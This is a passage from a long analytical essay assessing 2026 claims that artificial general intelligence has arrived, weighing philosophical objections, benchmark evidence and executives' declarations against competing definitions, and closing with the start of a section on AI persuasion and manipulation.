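$$30^{1000}\approx 10^{1477}$$

while the visible universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but considers this beside the point, because the example is meant to show only that good answers and intelligence are different things.

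He is right about that, but the third premise requires only that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, not conclusive evidence. The size of the table even supports Chen and colleagues' argument. Since no real machine can store an answer to every possible question, one that answers a wide range of unexpected questions has to work out at least some of its answers. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to establish.

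Maudlin's other objection is stronger. When we hear a person explain something well, what we should conclude depends partly on our knowing that they are human and aren't reading from a phone. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not if we know that the shop also sells very good imitations.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point precisely. Let $U$ mean that a student understands physics and $E$ that the student does well in an exam:

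$$\frac{P(U\mid E)}{P(\text{not }U\mid E)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(E\mid U)}{P(E\mid\text{not }U)}$$

Suppose a student is as likely as not to understand physics, and that 80% of students who understand it do well on an exam, compared with only 1% of those who don't. A good result makes the odds 80 to 1 that the student understands physics. If students can bring their phones, perhaps 40% of those who don't understand it will do well anyway, and the same result makes the odds only 2 to 1. A language model has trained on much of what a student could find with a phone, so the same exam result is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in an unaided person.

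So the fourth premise is false if it means that the same behaviour is always equally strong evidence of intelligence. It is more plausible if it means that we should judge people and machines by the same rules of evidence, since we would also discount a student's exam result if the student had already seen the questions. The discount should be smaller when the questions are really new, so GPT-6 Astra's results on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence than exam results, although training on similar games could still have helped.

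Maudlin would not accept even this. When another commenter asked whether he could ever judge a machine that works very differently from us to be intelligent on its performance alone, he answered, "No, of course not." He would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien that had evolved. Evolution is a reason to expect intelligence in a creature, but it isn't obvious why being engineered should rule it out in a machine, however well the machine does on new problems.

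### Does it matter how a machine works?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, expand on their short reply in *Nature*. They argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from a good answer what abilities produced it. Researchers in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason abstractly.

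Their more recent example is a study that asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The two groups often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

This is a good criticism of the models, but it is based on behaviour. The researchers found the difference by examining how people and models responded to uncertainty, not by looking inside either of them. The criticism therefore counts against the fifth premise, that the models behave like generally intelligent people, but doesn't affect the third. Similarly, we conclude that pigeons don't reason abstractly because they fail at almost everything else that requires abstract reasoning, not because we have studied the mechanism in their brains.

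Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, saying the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments. They cite Legg and Hutter, but Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the rewards an agent earns, regardless of how it earns them. Gubrud's earlier definition was about replacing people in industrial and military operations. The critics are right that many researchers wanted more than high scores on fixed tests, but the term never had a single original definition.

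They make a stronger point when they warn that companies train models for well-known benchmarks and that the results may not carry over to real work. Their economic evidence for this is fairly weak. It includes a 2025 estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that forecast depends on how widely businesses use AI as well as on what AI can do. Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8% on freelance projects in July 2026 is more recent and more direct evidence. It supports them, since a system with an expert's depth in all the domains Chen and colleagues list should be able to complete more of these projects.

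In *AI and the human mind* (2026), Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence argues that the comparison between people and machines is a false symmetry. He says we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what a language model does because engineers designed it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully account for the system's behaviour.

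No computer could meet that condition, because everything a computer does results from its program and hardware. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but his condition rules it out for any machine whose workings we know. The condition would also take away our reason for calling each other intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the human brain. But an explanation of how a system produces its answers can also be an explanation of how it thinks.

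We also know less about these models than Vannacci suggests. Engineers know what they trained a model to do, but often not what procedures the network developed to do it. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". As well as training models on prediction, developers now have them practise on huge numbers of problems and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers.

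Feser makes the stronger claim that we already know machines only simulate intelligence. He compares them to stage magicians. However good a trick is, we know it isn't real magic, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method to produce magic. In his view, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so a better program can only be a better simulation. He takes this distinction from Searle, whose best-known thought experiment describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

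The analogy works for magic because "magic" means something that ordinary physical methods can't achieve, but "intelligence" doesn't obviously mean that. A nerve cell also responds to chemical and electrical signals rather than to meanings, yet people understand what they read. Feser can answer that the human mind is more than a physical mechanism, as he believes, but then his case against AI depends on that much larger claim. One of his readers asks whether there is any specific task that a computer will never be able to do because it lacks real intelligence. If there is, we could use it to test the theory. Otherwise, the disagreement is about what to call the machine rather than what it can do.

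Chen and colleagues take the opposite position, functionalism, the view that a mental ability is a matter of what a system does rather than what it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, identifies this as the theory behind their claim. Functionalism is a respectable view in philosophy, but many of their critics reject it. Ali Hasan, another Daily Nous commenter, points out that they rely on it without argument when they count a system as having a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. Searle would reply that the man with the rulebook could make such predictions in Chinese and still have no idea what they meant.

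Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two kinds of objection to how a machine works. An empirical objection is that a machine with a certain design will never pass the test, which is disproved if one does. A prescriptive objection is that passing isn't enough, because the machine must also have the right design. They reject prescriptive objections because critics who think the test isn't good enough should propose a better one. This is a fair reply to critics who expect the wrong mechanism to cause failures, since they should be able to name those failures. It doesn't answer Feser, who thinks that no test of behaviour could be good enough.

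### Memory and learning

Critics most often say that machines lack lasting learning, learning from few examples, independent goals, a body, reliability and originality. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 requirements and offers a sensible rule for choosing them, which is that each must be something any general intelligence would need, not just something humans happen to have. It is easy to confuse the two because humans are the only agreed example.

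Lasting learning is the most serious gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and Agüera y Arcas, who has no doubt that models are generally intelligent, still calls long-term memory unsolved. He told the Poggio Lab that the best models can take in about as much text as *The Lord of the Rings* at once, which no person can do. But they do worse as a conversation gets longer and the user changes direction, because they can't forget what no longer matters. A model's first answer to a long, complicated request is sometimes much better than its answer after a lot of back and forth.

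David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs memory, and doesn't think that such people lack general intelligence. It would be odd to say that someone who can reason about any subject lost their intelligence when they stopped forming new memories. But Chen and colleagues start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can, and someone who can't form new memories doesn't meet that definition, since they can't do things like learn a new job. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand instant learning, which people can't do either. That is fair, but people do learn slowly and keep what they have learned, whereas a model with fixed internal values keeps nothing unless its harness stores notes. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show lasting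 learning, since the games take only minutes.

A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) raises the related question of whether the thing we are calling intelligent is the model, one conversation with it, or everything that all its copies are doing. With people, the body and its memories settle the question. With machines, we can for most purposes just choose to test a particular model with a particular harness.

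Learning from few examples is a different ability. Children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but it does not answer anyone who shares Chollet's view that intelligence is the efficiency of learning. If both masters took up an unfamiliar game, we would expect the faster learner to do better at it. Elisa Freschi adds, on Daily Nous, that the gap between a child and a model is too large to be only a difference of speed, and that the simplest explanation is that the child recognises patterns while the model relies on the quantity of data.

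Her explanation fits how a model is trained better than what it can do afterwards. Once trained, a model can often learn a new task from two or three examples in its instructions, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed out in 2023. Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. AI therefore no longer always needs vast amounts of data to learn something new. Models do need vast amounts to reach that point. Whether this should count against them depends on whether we compare their training with only a child's first few years or also with the evolution that shaped the child's brain, a question the chess-master reply does not address.

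### Goals

Language models usually act only when someone gives them a task, but Chen and colleagues argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this argument needs much more support. He considers it plausible that a generally intelligent system has to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, the Oracle isn't generally intelligent, and the example just assumes that it is. A contributor to Leiter Reports develops the objection, arguing that part of being intelligent is working out what is worth doing, since nobody has specified the task in an unfamiliar, open-ended situation. If the user always does this part, the contributor argues, the general intelligence belongs to the user, and the machine is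 a very versatile tool. The contributor also points out that the Greeks believed a god with purposes of his own was speaking through the Oracle.

But an oracle that could answer any question well could also say what would be worth doing. It would lack only the tendency to act on its answer. That looks like a difference in motivation, and an extremely clever person who never did anything without being asked would still be clever. The Oracle example therefore works if intelligence is a kind of competence, but not under definitions such as OpenAI's, which explicitly require autonomy.

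The 2026 systems are also less passive than the example suggests. Astra had to discover the goal of each ARC-AGI-3 game for itself, though the games' designers had chosen it. Another contributor to Leiter Reports notes that models which reason at length set themselves intermediate goals and return to them after a dead end. The contributor thinks models lack independent goals mostly because companies don't want unpredictable products, and says researchers have already experimented with agents that invent their own goals. If that is right, the lack of independent goals is not a fundamental limit of the technology.

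### A body

Some critics believe that intelligence depends on having a body. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) describes human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if our only contact with it were by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, even though they left him communicating almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

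Hawking is a poor example because, as Conner points out, he had a body and acted on his own initiative, with the help of technology. He had also grown up moving around and handling objects. His life shows that a person can use their intelligence with very little movement, but not that a mind could develop without ever having a body. The alien is imaginary, so that example can only show how we use the word "intelligent".

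Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, also notices an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define AGI by comparison with human abilities, then accuse critics of bias towards humans for including motor control. They can avoid the inconsistency by counting only mental tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they would then have to explain where thinking ends and physical skill begins.

One contributor to Leiter Reports gives an example of what models without bodies get wrong. The statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label a given number of its body parts. They drew a good possum, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. The contributor blames a lack of experience with real animals, since few people write down how to find an animal's ear. Someone who works on computer vision replied that developers had largely added the image software to existing language models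 as an afterthought, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years, which would mean the task does not require a body.

The philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, describes a limitation of learning from text that better engineering may not fix. Legal researchers have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have reasons that they don't write down, such as their views on economic policy, so these reasons are missing from the written opinions a model is trained on. But as another contributor replied, this looks like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, and the law students have the same problem.

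### Reliability and originality

Models sometimes produce false statements that sound completely confident. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and cognitive biases too, and that the problem is becoming less common. This shows that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, but it doesn't address differences in the kind of mistakes. A commenter on Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics they are unsure about, and would probably make their errors in those topics, whereas a model's errors are much harder to predict. The study of news ratings found something similar. Burnell and colleagues include knowing the limits of one's own knowledge among their ten cognitive faculties, so a serious weakness here counts against a system's depth even by Chen and colleagues' own standard.

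Recent systems are more reliable, but METR's estimate of an 80% success rate on three-hour software tasks is hard to judge without knowing how often a competent person would fail at the same tasks.

Critics who doubt that language models can be original call them "stochastic parrots" that recombine pieces of their training data without understanding them. A more technical version of this objection is that models can interpolate (fill in gaps between training examples) but can't extrapolate beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports thinks a model could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, because it has examples of both, but could never have written "Eleanor Rigby".

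The distinction is hard to apply to real models. On a graph with one variable, it is easy to see whether a new point lies between the old ones. But text varies in so many ways at once that, as another contributor explains, almost any new sentence lies outside the range of the training examples in some respect. By that measure, models extrapolate all the time. The complaint also applies to most people, who have never written anything like "Eleanor Rigby". Chen and colleagues are right that we can't demand revolutionary work from a machine as proof of *human-level* intelligence.

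One test of general intelligence is whether a machine can solve problems it hasn't seen, and the best evidence comes from mathematics. A Google DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new each year. By early 2026, AI had also helped to solve several of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A paper on this work, quoted at length by a contributor to Leiter Reports, describes the solved problems as "low-hanging fruit" that the right expert could easily have dealt with. Some of the solutions turned out to be in the literature already. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one problem, apparently without its authors noticing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that such results mostly reflect fast searching and recombination of known techniques.

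A person who applied known techniques to new cases would still be a competent mathematician, since most published mathematics does the same. The Erdős results so meet the standard for the second tier, though not for the third. They date from the beginning of 2026, and we can't infer from them what later systems can or can't discover.

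## The declarations of 2026 tested against each definition

The best-known claims in 2026 that AGI had arrived came from executives and investors who stood to gain if people believed them, and few of them defined the term. Their interests are a good reason to check which definition, if any, the evidence meets, though they don't make the claims false.

### Who declared it, and on what grounds

In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, how far away AGI was. Fridman defined it as an AI that could do Huang's job: start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*. He mentioned OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, and imagined a digital influencer or a simple app becoming an instant hit. He added that many people use such things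 for a couple of months before interest fades, and that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

Nvidia is worth far more than a billion dollars, so the last remark doesn't contradict his claim. But his example doesn't support the claim either, because Fridman had asked about growing and running a company, and a craze that fades in two months doesn't require either.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 had all reached AGI at about the same time. According to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026), his standard is "as smart as a person", and his evidence is that he considers the answers he gets better than almost any expert's 99% of the time. This is one person's impression of answers to his own questions, and models of that generation rarely matched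 professionals on finished work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Andreessen also said ChatGPT "blew right through" the Turing test when it came out in 2022. Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment doesn't support that date, since interrogators could usually spot GPT-4o, a later model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler recounts. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

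It is unclear which definition Jensen Huang had in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used "systems generally smarter than humans", a definition the article wrongly attributes to OpenAI's Charter. The AGI Society, a research association, found no particular definition or test in his statement. OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

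Three days after the launch, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. Huang credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and promised that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web notes that Nvidia had also invested \$30 billion in OpenAI in February. Brockman had expressed doubt and Fridman had given a definition in March, but Huang did neither.

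### The specialists who disagreed

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that no definition was stable enough to support the claim. Her objection, unlike Walsh's, would apply however many abilities Astra had.

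Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). He also called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Two early AGI researchers who had wanted AGI long before the companies did were also unconvinced. Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. Goertzel's objection concerns what the model can do now, while Bach's concerns how it learned and is close to Chollet's view.

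### From AGI to superintelligence

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of prime numbers. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), volunteers who maintain Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library of formal mathematics have verified the proof.

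Two days later, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't identify the system he meant or give specific evidence. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued that a machine able to do this had surpassed the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he accepts that other fields need specialised knowledge and context, but says a lack of "raw intelligence" was not what held the models back.

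Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing like either. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else. That comparison is unfair, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use versions of Claude for many kinds of work.

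Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried one of those versions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on such work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he first defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and asks whether the model meets that definition. He told it to launch a business that would earn \$20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and designed a newsletter to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped the experiment before the business opened because he worried that customers would pay for something poor.

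Mollick also asked Fable for an original research paper. The paper found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from \$50 to \$1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. He rated the paper better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. Fable had also not properly registered its plans in advance, as he had asked it to do. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI. Neither Huang nor Brockman seems to have retracted his own, stronger claim.

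### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society compared the model with the tests researchers had proposed for AGI. Besides the imitation game and the coffee test, these include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from its design, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which is based on the jobs people do. The society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities researchers have proposed as criteria.

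OpenAI had also announced a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, within days of the two men's statements. The society warned against counting this as Astra's achievement. OpenAI attributed the proof to a more capable internal model and had used Astra only to convert it into a form a computer could check. Generality is a claim about a single system, and having one model that can prove theorems and another that can run a business doesn't show that any single system can do both. The same applies to the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude, not Astra.

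The society's table has a milder version of this problem. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it uses results from earlier GPT models instead of Astra, though it marks these entries clearly. A newer model would probably do as well, but that isn't certain, because GPT-4.5's success at seeming human depended heavily on its instructions.

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus cited a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give \$2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give \$20,000. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

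They expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, experts two, and only the most proficient people the other four. In the order they list them, these are:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
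- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **The most proficient people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as feasible if it would take about \$1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems.

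A machine that did everything on the first two lines would score only six points. To reach eight, it would also have to convert proofs and win at least one of the prizes, or do two things worthy of a prize, which hardly any human could do. A reader commented on the original post that these tasks verge on superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality. A system with fewer could still be general, so the list is much better for supporting a claim of AGI than for refuting one.

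The judges don't seem to have credited AI with any of the tasks. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. A short news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, says that he later credited Astra with one or two, without saying which.

The video games are a plausible candidate after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, although the bet covers almost any new game, not just short and simple ones. Converting proofs is another. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But the bet's suggested test requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and one enormous proof doesn't show that kind of reliability.

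The Riemann proof might be a great enough discovery for the Nobel-level task, but it doesn't qualify because Alpöge guided the work for months. AI seems further from winning the literary prizes. In the same post, Mowshowitz, who generally takes AI progress very seriously, says AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing.

### Verdicts

In the table, "met" means that a system has reached the threshold, "not met" means that the evidence shows current systems fall short of it, and "untested" means that nobody seems to have run an adequate test. The table omits Legg and Hutter's formula and Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties because neither sets a threshold for AGI.

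| Definition | Threshold | Best current evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Interrogators are right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | They were right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without a persona | Met |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Many kinds of task, including ones no engineer prepared | Chatbots have done this since 2023 | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | Expert-level results in many fields, but no lasting learning without outside notes | Not met (they say met) |
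| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | The 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks | No published rating of a 2026 model | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Untested on 2026 models |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Astra beat the human baseline on most levels of short games | Untested on longer learning |
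| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | The best agent matched professionals on 15.8% of freelance projects | Not met |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | Not stated | No agreed measure | Untested |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Match strong professionals on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | The same freelance projects | Not met |
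| AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | The same freelance projects | Not met |
| Gubrud | Replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation | Robots still struggle with ordinary physical tasks | Not met |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Start, grow and run a billion-dollar company | Fable 5.2 planned a small business but never ran it | Untested |
| Andreessen | "As smart as a person" | His own impression of the answers | Untested |
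| One Useful Thing | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Strong but uneven work from Fable 5.2 | Not met ("almost") |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | One or two at most | Not met |

The two definitions that systems have clearly met require conversation or breadth, but not the ability to finish long projects or remember what was learned last month. The verdict on the Charter is the most likely to change. It rests on July figures, which predate Astra and Fable 5.2. The best rate must have more than tripled since then to reach "most". That would be a very large jump, though the rate was already rising fast.

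### Is the dispute about facts or words?

Some of the dispute arises because "AGI" is a vague term, like "bald". Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, but nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Some philosophers call a vague statement definitely true only if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise, and definitely false only if it is false on all of them. By this standard, a pocket calculator definitely isn't an AGI, while "AGI has arrived" is currently neither definitely true nor definitely false. Brockman's "gray, fuzzy thing" is therefore more accurate than Huang's unqualified announcement.

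Whether someone is bald depends mainly on how much hair they have. People who argue about AGI also disagree about what to count, such as physical work or autonomy, so agreeing on a pass mark wouldn't be enough to end the argument.

Each side also accuses the other of moving the goalposts. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, complains that sceptics keep pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. It says that Marcus helped to write the definition in Hendrycks and colleagues and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks. But he had made his bet on those tasks ten months before that paper came out. An earlier bet is better evidence that he moved the goalposts. Marcus (2022) offered Musk \$100,000 on five tasks and required three of them for AGI, or 60%, whereas the later bet requires 80% of a list that includes three prize-level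 achievements. However, the later list is easier in one respect, because it leaves out physical tasks.

Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, before the declarations of 2026, which is the right way to avoid the charge of fitting a definition to a system. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously "across domains" by learning, collaborating and building tools. But a system at the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could reach this stage without being autonomous or general, so Forrester's verdict that Astra has reached it doesn't show that Astra meets the main definition.

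The people declaring AGI have also changed their criteria. TechSpot points out that Huang has announced AGI's arrival twice on different grounds, citing agents like OpenClaw in March and Astra in September. Musser describes a longer history in which researchers responded to each advance, from chess to chatbots, by redrawing the boundary between machines and people to keep the two apart, while AI companies now try to erase it.

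It is fair to replace a test when a machine has passed it by a shortcut, but not merely because a machine has passed it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. Once his examiners knew this, they were right to want a harder test.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the word "general". In late 2025 he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, and only seems general to us because we can't imagine most of the problems we are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any real mind has to specialise to some extent, but a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun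 replied that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and he was mostly right, since both men accept that people can learn a great deal but aren't good at everything. It is still a factual question how much a real brain can learn in a lifetime, which might be shorter than the "enough time" Hassabis assumes.

Some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable, according to Fortune (2026), and others think companies like it because it's easy to claim progress towards a vague goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* made a similar case in 2025, and Cotra would rather talk about self-sufficient AI populations. Dropping the term would make people name the ability they mean, which would have improved most of the statements above. Dropping it wouldn't help with laws and policies that already use it, and people would probably soon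 argue about "superintelligence" in the same way, as Musk and LeCun already do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports LeCun's objection that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. It also reports one reply, that the 17-year-old had trained for 17 years.

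### What an experiment could settle

We can find out which disagreements are real by dropping the word "AGI" and seeing where people's predictions still differ. Walsh predicts that an eight-year-old can do simple things that Astra can't. Researchers could check this by giving both the same tasks at a computer. Specialists could test Andreessen's 99% just as easily by comparing answers from a model and an expert without knowing which is which. Someone could also grade Astra on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, or let Fable 5.2 actually run its business for a year.

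People have already changed their minds because of bets like this. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who mocked inflated predictions about AI in 2025, bet that AI would not write a paper good enough for a prestigious mathematics journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. He and his opponent had agreed on what would settle the bet, so they did not need to argue about whether the machine was intelligent.

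*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a broader "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs whatever tasks they like and doesn't show them to the machine or the human beforehand. Developers therefore can't train on the questions, but the result would depend on which tasks the judge chose.

The most important factual disagreement is about whether success in mathematics will carry over to other work. Wang thinks the models already have enough raw intelligence for nearly everything. Marcus thinks the methods work mainly where a computer can check the answer. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as expecting them to work on anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Researchers could test these views by giving one model problems that are equally hard for experts, only some of which have answers a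 computer can check. If Marcus is right, the model should do much worse on the problems a computer can't check.

No experiment can decide whether a machine must make coffee, start tasks by itself or beat professionals to count as AGI. Johnson's complaint that the Charter values paid work above care and ethical judgement is also about what the term should measure. More test results wouldn't persuade Feser either, who thinks that no behaviour could prove a machine intelligent. Huang and Marcus could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. For most practical purposes, agreement on what it can do would be more useful than agreement on the name.

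## Persuasion, manipulation and indoctrination

Whatever we call them, systems like Astra can discuss almost any subject with anyone for as long as the person likes. Some people fear that governments or companies could use this ability to indoctrinate whole populations, while others hope it could talk people out of false beliefs. Experiments have mostly measured whether these systems can persuade people, which isn't enough to show that they can indoctrinate them.

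Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It can be fair or unfair, since a doctor who explains a scan and a salesman who lies about a car can both persuade. To measure persuasion, researchers only have to ask people how strongly they agree with a claim and compare the answers of those who had a conversation about it with the answers of those who didn't.

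In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat "persuasion and manipulation" as a single risk, in which a model causes large shifts of opinion through dialogue, "especially when changes are achieved via unfair cognitive influence". The word "especially" means that changing minds with good arguments counts as a risk too. They also trained models to be harder to persuade, which cut the models' opinion-shift scores by up to 62.36%. We can't tell from the score alone whether such a model has learned to recognize bad arguments or to ignore good ones.

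### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what this involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, but there is a good counterexample to each.

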